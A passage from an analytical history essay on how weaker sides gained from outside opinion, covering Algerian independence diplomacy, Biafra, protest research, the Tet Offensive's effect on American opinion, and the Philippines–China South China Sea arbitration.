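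France threatened to break relations with states that recognised Algeria's provisional government, but it could not do so every time because it had little to gain from losing its embassies across the Arab world and Africa. Each recognition that went unpunished made the next one easier. Connelly's *Rethinking the Cold War and Decolonization* (2001) describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly embraced the provisional government's foreign minister, Belkacem Krim, during the UN General Assembly's session in the autumn of 1960.

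Votes at the UN moved in the same direction. In December 1958 a resolution recognising the Algerians' right to independence won 35 votes to 18. Important resolutions need two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, so it fell one vote short, and it would have passed if one opponent had abstained. The United States abstained for the first time on such a resolution. De Gaulle was furious, and the French ambassador in Washington later said the abstention was the basic cause of France's decision to withdraw its Mediterranean fleet from NATO command.

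### Losing the fighting

De Gaulle's new commander in Algeria, Maurice Challe, began a series of large offensives in February 1959. Electrified fences, minefields and artillery along the borders already kept most FLN troops in Tunisia and Morocco from re-entering Algeria. Connelly cites French estimates of the results, though these may overstate the army's success.

| Date | FLN forces inside Algeria | FLN position abroad |
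|---|---|---|
| Early 1957 | Close to 20,000 regular soldiers | The Assembly hopes for a "just solution" |
| March 1958 | Over 23,000 regulars; rebels hold almost 15,000 modern weapons | American and British mediators are at work on the Tunisian dispute |
| July 1959 | 13,300 regulars; fewer than 10,000 modern weapons | At least 15 states recognise the provisional government |
| May 1961 | Under 15,000 fighters, in groups of ten or twenty | France negotiates with the provisional government at Evian |

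The provisional government was in poor shape too. Its president, Ferhat Abbas, offered to resign in 1959. He called the border defences the key problem and could only urge his colleagues to hold on for another year or two.

De Gaulle nevertheless decided that summer to offer Algerians a choice that included independence. He told officers at Challe's headquarters that France must act "in such a way that the world understands it", and said privately that he hoped to defuse the UN debate at the end of September. One of his ministers had described the decision as a choice between France's Algerian policy and its international policy. These statements are the best direct evidence that foreign opinion affected de Gaulle, but they are stronger evidence that it influenced the timing of his offer than that it was a reason for making it.

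In a speech on 16 September 1959, de Gaulle said that Algerians would choose between independence, full integration with France and self-government in association with France. The provisional government replied on 28 September that it would pursue any chance of peace, but objected that a choice requiring French approval was not self-determination. A delegate at the United Nations gave much of the credit for the offer to de Gaulle and some to the Algerians' determination and the UN.

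France's own framing of Algeria as part of France had also become harder to maintain, because it let Algerian Muslims claim the same votes, wages and welfare as anyone in Paris. In October 1958 de Gaulle promised Algeria 400,000 new jobs and homes for a million people. But he also asked how the French body could absorb ten million Muslims who would soon be twenty million, then forty. He could keep the framing only by accepting consequences that he and many French voters did not want.

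### The vote of 1960 and the Evian Accords

In December 1960 large crowds of Muslims marched in Algiers with FLN flags during a visit by de Gaulle, and soldiers and settlers killed more than a hundred people. On 19 December the UN General Assembly (1960) recognised "the right of the Algerian people to self-determination and independence" and a UN responsibility to help bring it about. Sixty-three states voted in favour, 8 voted against, and 27, including the United States and Britain, abstained, while France did not vote (voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Question of Algeria*, 1960).

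Some members had changed their minds, and the Assembly had also grown, from 80 members at the vote of February 1957 to 99 at this one, mostly because new African states had joined. The new states did not all support the FLN. Six of the eight votes against came from African countries that France had ruled until that year, such as Ivory Coast and Gabon, and the other two came from Portugal and South Africa.

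The draft had gone further than the final resolution by calling for a referendum under UN control. According to the United Nations record, Venezuela's delegate supported the draft but asked to change "Decides" to "Recommends", since the Assembly could not impose a decision. Assembly votes on decolonisation are still not binding, though Mauritius made good use of them after 2017.

The 1960 vote mostly confirmed what France had already conceded. The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Question of Algeria* notes that both parties had accepted self-determination as the basis for a solution. But the resolution also called for respect for Algeria's "unity and territorial integrity", which was still in dispute. France hoped to keep the Sahara, where it had found oil and was testing nuclear weapons. The first talks at Evian opened in May 1961 and failed largely over the Sahara. De Gaulle gave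 way on it in September.

The two sides signed the Evian Accords on 18 March 1962, agreeing to a ceasefire and a referendum. Algerians voted almost unanimously for independence in July. France kept a naval base for fifteen years, its desert test sites for five, and a large share in the oil. Connelly's upper figure for the war's deaths is half a million, and most of the settlers fled.

### Other reasons for France to leave

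About 25,000 French soldiers died in the war, and France kept around half a million men in Algeria, many of them conscripts. The political scientist Gil Merom argues in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that educated citizens in democracies come to reject both the casualties and the brutality that such wars require. French voters did want to be done with Algeria, and three-quarters of those who voted in a January 1961 referendum backed self-determination. De Gaulle said that April that Algeria cost France more than it brought in. Casualties alone don't explain the timing well, because France made its biggest concessions after the rebels had been weakened most. But victory would have left France with a permanent garrison and an enormous development bill, so the burden of keeping Algeria could explain much of the outcome even without diplomatic pressure at the United Nations.

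De Gaulle's wider aims fit the timing better. He wanted nuclear weapons, independence from Washington and leadership of Europe, and an endless colonial war stood in the way of all three. Clancy-Smith (2012), in *The End of Empire and the Transnational System*, credits Connelly with showing that de Gaulle was less of a visionary than his admirers have claimed. They say he planned to leave Algeria from the start, but he spent his first two years back in power fighting hard, including for recognition abroad, and changed his offers as he went.

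Whatever foreigners thought, the coalitions of the Fourth Republic, the parliamentary regime that collapsed in 1958, were too weak to make peace against the wishes of the army and the settlers. De Gaulle had the authority to overrule them, and he needed it when four generals attempted a coup in Algiers in April 1961. If France had had no leader of his standing, the same UN votes might have led to a military government.

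The FLN had to survive for diplomacy to help it. The Toynbee Prize Foundation (2016), introducing an interview with the historian Jeffrey Byrne, attributes the FLN's success to both guerrilla war and diplomacy. Tunisia and Morocco sheltered an army that France could not attack without widening the war, and the mass demonstrations of December 1960 made it hard to claim that the rebels represented nobody.

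These explanations overlap with the diplomatic one, since foreign criticism made the war more damaging to France and interfered with de Gaulle's other plans. Connelly shows that French ministers timed and worded their peace proposals with the Assembly in mind, and that the FLN obtained money, shelter and recognition through its work abroad, but he cannot establish what de Gaulle would have done if the Assembly had never discussed Algeria. He concedes that international support mattered partly because both sides believed it did, and that it often fell short of what the FLN hoped for.

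### Biafra's failed appeal

Five years after Algerian independence, the eastern region of Nigeria declared itself the Republic of Biafra. It had a strong claim on foreign sympathy. Mobs and soldiers in northern Nigeria had killed thousands of easterners in 1966, and the federal government's blockade caused a famine in which a million or more people may have died. Biafra hired a public relations firm in Geneva, and photographs of starving children appeared in newspapers across Europe and America in the summer of 1968. Churches and charities organised a huge airlift of food. But only five states recognised Biafra, and it surrendered in January 1970.

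Publicity brought Biafra food but not the votes of other governments. John Stremlau's *The International Politics of the Nigerian Civil War* (1977) describes how African governments held to the borders they had inherited, because most of them feared secession at home. Opposing a European empire, as the FLN had asked them to do, carried little risk for them, but supporting Biafra would have set a precedent that their own minorities might use. In September 1968 the Organisation of African Unity, meeting in Algiers, called for Nigeria to remain united, and only the four African states that had recognised Biafra voted against.

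No UN member state brought Biafra before the General Assembly. The secretary-general, U Thant, said in January 1970 that the UN had never accepted the secession of part of a member state. The principle of territorial integrity, which had helped the FLN keep the Sahara, worked against the Biafrans.

Biafra was also in a worse practical position than the FLN. Federal troops surrounded it, it had no friendly neighbour like Tunisia to shelter an army, and both Britain and the Soviet Union armed its enemy. De Gaulle sent it weapons but withheld recognition. Biafra's failure suggests that the FLN succeeded in large part because it asked for something its audience already wanted to grant.

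### Measuring how far third parties move

Single cases cannot show how much an appeal to outsiders changes. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) tries to measure this effect for black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, where the audience was the white majority. He compared newspaper headlines, speeches in Congress, opinion polls and county election results with records of where protests took place and whether protesters used violence. Coverage and discussion of civil rights increased after nonviolent protests, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Violence by protesters turned attention towards crime and riots.

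The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violence, Wasow used rainfall. Riots broke out in more than a hundred cities after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but fewer people riot in the rain. If April rain affects November votes only by preventing riots, comparing wet and dry places shows the riots' effect. He estimated that the riots moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to elect Richard Nixon.

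That assumption about rain is the weak point. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (2024), Jonathan Mellon found 194 other variables that researchers had linked to the weather, and rain might affect the outcome through any of them. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties provide far fewer independent comparisons than their number suggests. Riots also may not always alienate voters. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot.

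The estimates for nonviolent protest are smaller and more believable. A shift of two points decides a close election without changing most people's minds. The shift also came from voters who lived near the protests and could punish or reward the politicians responsible. American television viewers in 1957 had much less reason to fear the FLN's bombs, which may be why the FLN lost less support abroad through its violence than Wasow's results would predict.

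*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, examines 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. It counts a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal and had a discernible part in bringing that about. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan's main explanation is that more people will join a nonviolent campaign. They add that repressing one is more likely to backfire, by turning soldiers, officials and foreign governments against the regime. Secession was the exception, since none of the few nonviolent attempts succeeded and fewer than one in ten violent ones did.

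The advantage has since shrunk in absolute terms. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones. She suggested that governments had learned to divide and discredit such movements, and that organisers relied too much on street demonstrations.

Critics object that the two groups of campaigns differed from the start. People may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak or sensitive to opinion, and take up arms where peaceful protest has failed or would be suicidal. Movements that the police crush at their first meeting never grow large enough to enter the data. Chenoweth and Stephan allow for this partly by comparing campaigns that faced similar kinds of government, but organisers know things about their own chances that datasets don't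 record.

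## Changing what counts as victory: the Tet Offensive of 1968

The FLN gained support abroad while French troops were beating it in Algeria. Six years after the Evian Accords, communist forces in Vietnam lost the Tet Offensive militarily but gained from it politically inside the United States, the country they were fighting. The American government had made this possible by telling the public the previous autumn that the enemy was nearly exhausted, so even a failed attack could look like an American defeat.

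### The attacks and their cost

The United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam in 1965 to stop communist rebels from overthrowing the government in Saigon. Americans called the rebels the Viet Cong, and North Vietnam armed and reinforced them. Both sides usually observed a truce for Tet, the lunar new year. During the holiday at the end of January 1968, about 84,000 Viet Cong and North Vietnamese soldiers attacked towns and bases across the south. *The Tet Offensive* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, lists 36 of the 44 provincial capitals among their targets, along with 23 airfields and bases. Nineteen commandos raided the American embassy in Saigon.

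The planners expected the South Vietnamese army to collapse and the population to rise against its government, but neither happened. The attackers failed to hold any of their objectives. American and South Vietnamese troops retook most places within days, but Hue, the old imperial capital, took more than three weeks, and the fighting destroyed much of the city. Mass graves around Hue held more than 2,800 people, many of whom the communists had reportedly executed.

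The American command estimated that 45,000 of the enemy had died by the end of February. The historian Edwin Moïse writes in *The myths of the Tet Offensive* that this figure included 5,000 civilians and 5,000 political organisers, and that nobody can check it. The other 35,000 would have been about 14 per cent of the communists' military strength in the south. More than 3,600 Americans and 7,600 South Vietnamese soldiers died by the end of March.

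The heavy fighting went on for months, so Moïse rejects the claim by many later writers that the offensive destroyed the Viet Cong in a few weeks. An average of 782 Americans died in action each month in 1967, compared with 2,124 in February 1968 and 2,169 in May, the highest monthly figure of the war.

### The promise of progress

General William Westmoreland, the American commander, was fighting a war of attrition. He hoped to kill enemy soldiers until North Vietnam's leaders lost the will to continue, so he measured progress mainly by counting enemy dead. Newspaper readers could not see this kind of progress on a map. As support for the war fell in 1967, President Lyndon Johnson ordered a publicity drive, later known as the Success Campaign, to convince them that the United States was making progress.

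Westmoreland flew home in November and told the National Press Club that the enemy's hopes were "bankrupt". He had already said that American troops might start to leave within two years. His headquarters told reporters that communist forces had shrunk from about 285,000 to at most 248,000 in a little over a year.

These numbers were unreliable. In August the head of military intelligence in Saigon had directed that estimates of enemy combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend", because he was convinced that strength really was falling. Headquarters had also stopped counting village militias as enemy forces, and the CIA thought headquarters' estimates were too low. American deaths should also have raised doubts, since, as Moïse points out, they ran at nearly twice the rate of 1966, when the enemy had supposedly been at its strongest.

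The campaign worked for a while. Approval of Johnson's handling of the war rose from 27 per cent in August to 40 per cent in November, according to Carroll's article for the polling company Gallup, *The Iraq-Vietnam Comparison*. But the government had also given the public a simple way to check its claims, because an enemy close to defeat should not be able to attack most of South Vietnam's provincial capitals.

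Westmoreland tried to reconcile the offensive with his earlier claims. He compared it to the Battle of the Bulge, Germany's last big attack in the west, which began in December 1944. That attack failed and left the German army weaker, and Germany surrendered five months later. Westmoreland's comparison might have persuaded people if the communists had collapsed by the summer of 1968, but they launched another offensive in May.

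### Voters and advisers

Gallup had been asking since 1965 whether the United States had made a mistake in sending troops to Vietnam. The table gives some of Gallup's published results. The rest of each sample had no opinion.

| Date | A mistake (%) | Not a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 32 | 52 |
| July 1967 | 41 | 48 |
| October 1967 | 46 | 44 |
| December 1967 | 45 | 46 |
| Early February 1968 | 46 | 42 |
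| Late February 1968 | 49 | 41 |
| April 1968 | 48 | 40 |
| August 1968 | 53 | 35 |

Opposition was growing before Tet. The share calling the war a mistake rose by 13 points during 1967, and by only 4 points between December and late February. But the share defending the war fell by 6 points during 1967 and by another 6 between December and April, so Tet did speed up the loss of committed supporters.

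Other answers changed more sharply. Digital History's *Public Opinion and the Vietnam War* compares Gallup results from before and after the offensive. Approval of Johnson's handling of the war fell from 39 to 26 per cent, and the share of people who called themselves hawks, meaning they wanted to step up the fighting, fell from 60 to 41 per cent.

This took time. While the offensive was under way in February, 53 per cent wanted the United States to fight harder, even if that risked a clash with China or the Soviet Union, and only 24 per cent wanted to wind the war down, according to History News Network's *Did Public Opinion Really Shift After Tet?*. In March Senator Eugene McCarthy, who opposed the war, won about 42 per cent of the vote against Johnson in the New Hampshire primary. The political scientist Philip Converse and his colleagues later found that McCarthy's voters included both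 people who wanted to withdraw and people who were unhappy that Johnson was not fighting hard enough, and that the second group was larger by about three to two.

Johnson's advisers changed their minds too. Westmoreland asked for another 206,000 troops, which seemed to contradict his claim that he had just won a great victory. Johnson ordered a review by his incoming defence secretary, Clark Clifford, who recommended refusing the request and scaling down the war. Most of the "Wise Men", a group of senior statesmen who had previously supported Johnson's policy, gave the same advice. They also had to consider the cost. Sending so many troops would have meant calling up reserves, and in mid-March a run on the dollar forced the London gold market to close.

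On 31 March Johnson announced on television that he was stopping the bombing of most of North Vietnam and wanted negotiations. He then said he would not stand for re-election. He had been thinking about retiring before Tet, partly because of his health, so the offensive may not fully explain that decision.

The United States did not give up the war that spring. Johnson sent about 40,000 reinforcements, and American troop numbers kept rising until April 1969. Moïse calculates that American aircraft dropped 47 per cent more bombs on Indochina in the year after the offensive began than in the year before. The historian Andrew Priest considers the idea that public opinion ended the war perhaps the most pervasive myth about it. Tet helped limit the American commitment and bring about talks, but the last American combat troops left only in 1973, and North Vietnam still needed a conventional invasion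 to take Saigon in 1975.

### Johnson and Tierney on judging who won

In *Failing to Win* (2006), the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney explain reactions like these by distinguishing two ways people decide who has won. In "scorekeeping", people compare each side's gains and losses with its aims. In "match-fixing", their verdict depends on what they expected, a few striking events, and pressure from leaders, the press and other people.

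FPRI's summary of *Failing to Win* gives two American examples. Forty-one servicemen died in 1975 in a botched attempt to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, yet Americans regarded the operation as a triumph. They regarded the intervention in Somalia from 1992 to 1994 as a disaster, although it saved thousands of lives.

Tet fits the match-fixing account well. On a simple count of cities held and soldiers lost, the United States and South Vietnam won. But the Success Campaign had raised expectations, and the embassy raid made a vivid story even though every attacker was dead or captured within hours. The public also heard politicians and former officials turning against the war. Johnson and Tierney go further in their newspaper article *The Wars of Perception*, writing that the United States began to withdraw while reeling from the "supposed disaster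 at Tet". The troop figures suggest that the withdrawal followed Tet much more slowly than they imply.

Johnson and Tierney may also be too quick to treat the public's verdict as a mistake. Judging a battle by one's expectations can be reasonable if those expectations came from official claims that the battle disproved. The Americans aimed to wear the enemy down. On 31 January 1968 American intelligence put communist military strength at about 225,000. The communists then supposedly lost 35,000 dead in a month, yet the estimate for October was 251,000. Part of the increase came from new North Vietnamese troops, and intelligence officers admitted that they had missed about 24,000 men in January. Either way, attrition was not working as Westmoreland had said, and viewers who concluded from the television pictures that he was wrong were right on the main point.

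The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 raises a similar problem. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise on Yom Kippur, and Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967. Less than three weeks later, Israeli troops had crossed the canal into Egypt and surrounded an Egyptian army. Johnson and Tierney treat the war as an Israeli victory that felt like a defeat. Israelis remembered beating three neighbouring states in six days in 1967, and this time about 2,600 of their soldiers had died. The prime minister, Golda Meir, resigned the following April. Egypt still celebrates the crossing with a national holiday.

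But the Egyptians may not have been fooling themselves. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) classes Egypt's attack as a limited-aims strategy, in which a country tries to seize something valuable rather than destroy its enemy. President Anwar Sadat wanted a foothold across the canal and a new start to diplomacy. He kept most of the foothold, and Egypt recovered almost all of Sinai by 1982 under a peace treaty. Judged by Sadat's aims, Egypt did well, even without any match-fixing. Syria, which had hoped to retake the Golan Heights, did badly. Keeping score therefore requires deciding whose aims count and how long after the war to wait.

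### The press and the casualties

Peter Braestrup, who ran the Washington Post's Saigon bureau during the offensive, argued in *Big Story* (1977) that journalists had portrayed Tet as a disaster for the American and South Vietnamese armies and had not corrected the impression later. The book has been very influential, especially among military officers.

Moïse went through the reports Braestrup himself had collected and found hardly any that called Tet a communist military victory. On 14 February Walter Cronkite, the country's best-known news presenter, told viewers that the Viet Cong had suffered a military defeat. In his famous gloomy broadcast of 27 February he suggested that historians might call the battle a draw. Braestrup quoted an article in *Time* magazine but left out a sentence saying there was no doubt about "who won the actual battles".

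American generals were more alarmed in private than most reporters were in print. On 12 February Westmoreland cabled that he "desperately" needed reinforcements, and his chief of staff had a small team study the use of nuclear weapons in case of a catastrophe. Braestrup's case was stronger on particular errors, such as early reports that the commandos had got inside the embassy building. But those errors cannot explain why people doubted official claims that were wrong.

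The political scientist John Mueller thought casualties mattered more than any single event. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) he compared polls from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties multiplied by ten. The same rule can be written as:

fall in support = 15 × log₁₀(new total ÷ old total)

The first few thousand casualties therefore reduce support far more than the same number later. Total American combat deaths in Vietnam grew from about 2,300 at the end of 1965 to 17,000 two years later. If deaths rose in proportion to all casualties, the rule predicts a fall of 13 points. The share of people who said the war was not a mistake fell by that amount, from 59 per cent in March 1966 to 46 per cent in December 1967.

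The rule fits Tet less well. Another 3,600 deaths raised the total by about a fifth, which should have lowered support by about one point, but support fell by six points between December and April. Some of that drop could be sampling error. Another possible explanation is that recent casualties have an extra effect while the rate of loss is rising, as Scott Gartner and Gary Segura argued in 1998. Either way, casualties account for most of the decline before Tet, while shock and broken promises may explain some of the decline afterwards.

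### How often weaker sides win wars

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), Andrew Mack explained why public support could matter so much to the stronger side. A weak country under attack has to keep fighting to survive, but the strong country can survive a defeat, so its voters or rival politicians may eventually force it to stop even if its army is undefeated. Mack called this political vulnerability, and Vietnam was one of his main examples.

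Arreguín-Toft objects that strong countries often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as American leaders did in Vietnam. Mack's theory also does not explain why some of these wars end quickly. Arreguín-Toft argues instead that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's forces, while an indirect one attacks the enemy's will, through guerrilla war by the weak side or the abuse of civilians by the strong. The strong side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63 per cent of those in which their approaches differed. Wars of the second kind also lasted longer.

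Weaker sides won nearly 30 per cent of unequal wars between 1800 and 1998, and their success rate rose from 12 per cent in 1800–49 to 51 per cent in 1950–99. The figures are Arreguín-Toft's, reproduced in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a French Ministry of Defence note on his 2005 book.

These figures depend on several debatable choices:

- Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces, halves the stronger side's total, and includes the war if the result is still five times the weaker side's. A country with a little over three times its enemy's population and three times its army can therefore count as the strong side.
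- In the 2001 article he counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side. The 51 per cent in the book is 22 wars out of 43, so changing the result of one war would remove the majority.
- He treats a strategic bombing campaign that kills civilians as indirect if it continues after assessments have cast doubt on whether it works. That makes his theory look better, since failing campaigns are more likely to end up in the category that he expects to fail.
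- The United States fought in Vietnam in four different ways by his own count, but he gives the war a single label.

The 30 per cent is also well above the share of wars that weaker sides won by reframing. Guerrillas can win because a powerful ally supplies them, or because the occupier has a more urgent war elsewhere.

### What Hanoi intended

By Arreguín-Toft's reasoning, the communists should have lost at Tet because they fought a stronger army directly and in the open. Some of their own leaders feared defeat. North Vietnam's defence minister, Vo Nguyen Giap, thought a general offensive was premature, but Le Duan, the head of the Communist Party, pushed it through.

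The communist leaders had American politics in mind from the start. In *General Võ Nguyên Giáp and the Mysterious Evolution of the Plan* (2008), Merle Pribbenow argues that Hanoi wanted to open negotiations during the American election year and needed a military victory to bargain with. Tran Van Tra, who commanded communist forces in the south, later listed breaking the American will to fight among the offensive's aims, along with destroying the South Vietnamese army and toppling the government. By his account, the plan if the uprising failed was to wear the enemy down with further attacks until the communists could win or negotiate.

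Hanoi therefore hoped to change American policy, but mainly by winning battles. Another communist general, Tran Do, said the effect in the United States "had not been our intention" and called it a fortunate result. Both generals were speaking after the war, when they had reputations to protect.

A document from the time is better evidence. On 21 February 1968 the communist leaders in the south met to review the offensive, concluded that the South Vietnamese army was still falling apart, and ordered more attacks to destroy it. Moïse thinks they should have pulled back by then, and that their optimism turned a defeat into a disaster. If their main purpose had been to shock the American public, they had already achieved it.

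Le Duan deserves some credit for judgment. He noticed in 1967 that American support for the war was weakening, and he chose a kind of attack that nobody could hide. But Hanoi settled its plan in late summer, and Westmoreland did not give his most confident speeches until November. Much of the political effect came from promises the Americans made after the communists had decided to attack.

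## A ruling the stronger state rejected: the Philippines against China

Hanoi's political gains from Tet were partly accidental, but the Philippines deliberately set out to change its contest with China. It found a tribunal and turned its grievance into questions the tribunal could answer. It began arbitration over the South China Sea in January 2013, and in July 2016 the five arbitrators unanimously decided nearly every point in its favour. China took no part, rejected the result and has kept its ships and bases in the disputed waters.

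### A claim drafted around two obstacles

China claims the islands of the South China Sea and less clearly defined rights over most of its water. Chinese maps mark the area with a "nine-dash line" that passes close to the coasts of the Philippines, Vietnam and Malaysia. In 2012 Chinese and Philippine ships faced each other for weeks at Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 220 kilometres from the main Philippine island of Luzon. The Chinese ships stayed after the Philippine ships left, and the Philippine navy could not force them out.

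No court could decide who owned the shoal unless China agreed to a hearing. But both countries had ratified the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which one member can take another to arbitration without its consent. However, the convention does not cover land ownership, and it allows members to opt out of compulsory arbitration on certain subjects. China had opted out in 2006 for maritime boundaries, historic title, military activities and some law enforcement at sea.

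The Philippines' lawyers, led by the American litigator Paul Reichler, drafted the claim to avoid both obstacles. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration Award of 12 July 2016* (2016), the Philippines told the tribunal at the outset that it wanted no decision on sovereignty or boundaries and had "avoided raising subjects or making claims" that China had excluded. The Philippines instead asked what rights over the sea each rock or reef could generate, whoever owned it, and the convention has three possible answers to that question.

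| Natural condition of the feature | Rights over the surrounding sea | Example from the award |
|---|---|---|
| Under water at high tide | None of its own | Mischief Reef |
| Above water at high tide, but unable to sustain human habitation or economic life of its own (a "rock") | A territorial sea of 12 nautical miles | Scarborough Shoal |
| Above water at high tide and able to sustain either | A territorial sea, a continental shelf and an exclusive economic zone of 200 nautical miles | None in the Spratly Islands |

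In an exclusive economic zone, the coastal state alone controls the fish, oil and gas. A tiny island in open ocean would give a state rights over about 125,000 square nautical miles of sea, while a rock would give it rights over about 450.

### Three of the fifteen submissions

The Philippines asked for fifteen rulings, which it called submissions. In Submission 2, it asked the tribunal to find that China's claims inside the nine-dash line had no legal effect where they went beyond what the convention allows. This was a question of treaty interpretation, so the tribunal did not have to decide who owned any island.

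Submission 5 was harder to fit within the tribunal's powers. It asked for a finding that Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal, both in the Spratly Islands, belonged to the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. That sounds like a request to draw a boundary, which China had excluded. The argument for hearing it had three steps:

1. Both features lie within 200 nautical miles of the Philippine coast and are under water at high tide, so they generate no rights for anyone.
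2. China could have a competing right to those waters only if some other feature it claimed nearby were a full island with its own 200-mile zone.
3. If there is no such island, the two countries' zones do not overlap there, and the tribunal has no boundary to draw.

The argument depended on the second step, which was weakest at Itu Aba, the largest natural island in the Spratlys. Taiwan keeps a garrison there, and China claims the island too. If the arbitrators had found that Itu Aba was a full island, they would have lost the power to decide submission 5 and several complaints that relied on it. The Philippines had not asked the arbitrators to classify Itu Aba, but they had to examine it anyway.

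The tribunal declined to rule on part of Submission 14, in which the Philippines complained that Chinese vessels were obstructing supplies to its marines at Second Thomas Shoal. The marines were stationed aboard the *Sierra Madre*, an old warship the Philippines had deliberately grounded there in 1999. The tribunal considered the standoff a military activity, and China had excluded military activities from arbitration.

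The same submission covered China's building of artificial islands, which China might also have called military. But Chinese leaders had repeatedly assured the world that the construction was civilian, and the tribunal would not call it military when China had denied that it was. This is close to what Krebs and Jackson call rhetorical coercion, because China could have used the exception only by contradicting its own reassurances.

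### The ruling on jurisdiction

In February 2013 China sent the claim back, saying that the core of the dispute was territory. The Philippines had chosen one of the five arbitrators. China declined to choose one, so the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a separate court, appointed the other four. Under the convention a case can continue without one of the parties, but the arbitrators must still be satisfied that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is sound.

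China did publish a position paper in December 2014, which the tribunal treated as a formal objection. In it, China gave a rival account of the dispute, arguing that it was really about sovereignty and that, even if it did concern the convention, it was still part of a boundary dispute. China added that the two countries had agreed to settle their differences by negotiation. The sovereignty argument had some force, since the Philippines had gone to arbitration after losing control of a shoal and evidently cared about more than the classification of reefs.

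On 29 October 2015 the tribunal rejected all three arguments. *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), a summary by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the case's registry, gives the reasons. The tribunal accepted that the two countries disagreed about sovereignty, but thought it could answer the Philippines' questions without settling that disagreement or helping either side's claim to an island. It treated a state's entitlement to a maritime zone as a separate question from where to draw the boundary between overlapping zones. It also found that the 2002 declaration between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), on which China relied, was a political text that did not rule out arbitration. The tribunal found that it had jurisdiction over seven of the Philippines' submissions, postponed the decision on jurisdiction for seven others and asked the Philippines to clarify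 the last.

Some lawyers outside China, including the German scholar Stefan Talmon, also doubted that the tribunal had jurisdiction. Mischief Reef shows the difficulty. China says it owns the reef, and submission 4 asked the tribunal to find that no state could own it. A ruling for the Philippines would defeat a claim of ownership, however the tribunal described it. The arbitrators answered that a reef under water at high tide is legally seabed rather than land, so the law of the sea governs it. That answer is respectable, but it shows how much depended on who had the authority to describe the dispute. The convention gives that authority to the tribunal, and China accepted this when it ratified the convention in 1996.

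### The award

By the time the tribunal considered the reefs, China had buried several of them under sand and concrete. The convention classifies a feature by its natural condition, so the tribunal hired a hydrographer and obtained old surveys from British and French archives. It disagreed with the Philippines about two reefs, which it found were above water at high tide.

China had excluded disputes over "historic title" from arbitration, so the tribunal first had to decide whether that exclusion covered the nine-dash line. It decided that it did not, because it interpreted "historic title" as sovereignty over bays and other waters near the shore, whereas China was claiming rights to resources. It then found no legal basis for those rights. Countries negotiating the convention had considered protecting old fishing rights in other states' economic zones but rejected the idea. The arbitrators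 also found no evidence that China had ever controlled the waters exclusively. Chinese crews had long fished there, but so had others, and the waters were then high seas open to everyone.

The arbitrators also found that every Spratly feature above water at high tide was legally a rock, including Itu Aba. Garrisons supplied from outside did not count as habitation, and neither did visiting fishermen or the Japanese companies that had tried to mine guano in the 1920s and 1930s. This was a strict reading, and the United States and Japan both claim 200-mile zones around remote islets that would probably fail it. The tribunal also classed Thitu, which the Philippines holds, as a rock, but the Philippines lost little because its main islands already give it a zone covering much of the same water.

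Because no Chinese zone overlapped that of the Philippines, the tribunal could find that China had violated Philippine rights by obstructing fishing and oil exploration and by building on Mischief Reef. It also found that China had severely damaged coral reefs, endangered Philippine ships and worsened the dispute during the case. It held that Filipino and Chinese fishermen both had traditional rights at Scarborough Shoal, and that China had wrongly kept the Filipinos out.

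### China's answer and the three warfares

China's government called the award null and void, and the next day it issued a white paper restating its historic rights. It had been preparing other governments for its rejection of the award. Shortly before the ruling, its foreign ministry claimed that more than 60 countries supported its position. The *Arbitration Support Tracker*, published by the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of a Washington think tank, identified 65 countries that China seemed to be counting and found that only 31 had publicly confirmed their support.

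Many Western analysts connect this campaign with the "three warfares", which the Chinese army adopted as part of its political work in 2003. Public opinion warfare aims to win support at home and abroad. Psychological warfare aims to weaken an opponent's will or confuse its decision-making. Legal warfare aims to build a legal case for China's actions and undermine the opponent's. Schiffman reports that President Jiang Zemin had already told Chinese experts in 1996 to "be adept at using international law as a weapon".

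All three elements appear in the dispute. China counted supporters, sent large ships to confront small ones, and published legal papers. The doctrine may not explain any particular act, since most governments in a territorial dispute would try to do the same things. Schiffman, an American military lawyer, also quotes a Chinese text that recommends arguing for one's own side even where it has broken the law, as lawyers do in much litigation.

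China has also continued to make its own laws. In 2021 it authorised its coast guard to use force against foreign vessels in waters it claims. It declared baselines, the lines from which a state measures its territorial sea, around Scarborough Shoal in November 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a nature reserve there. The reserve allows China to present its control of the shoal as conservation, an issue on which the tribunal had ruled against it.

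### Three presidents

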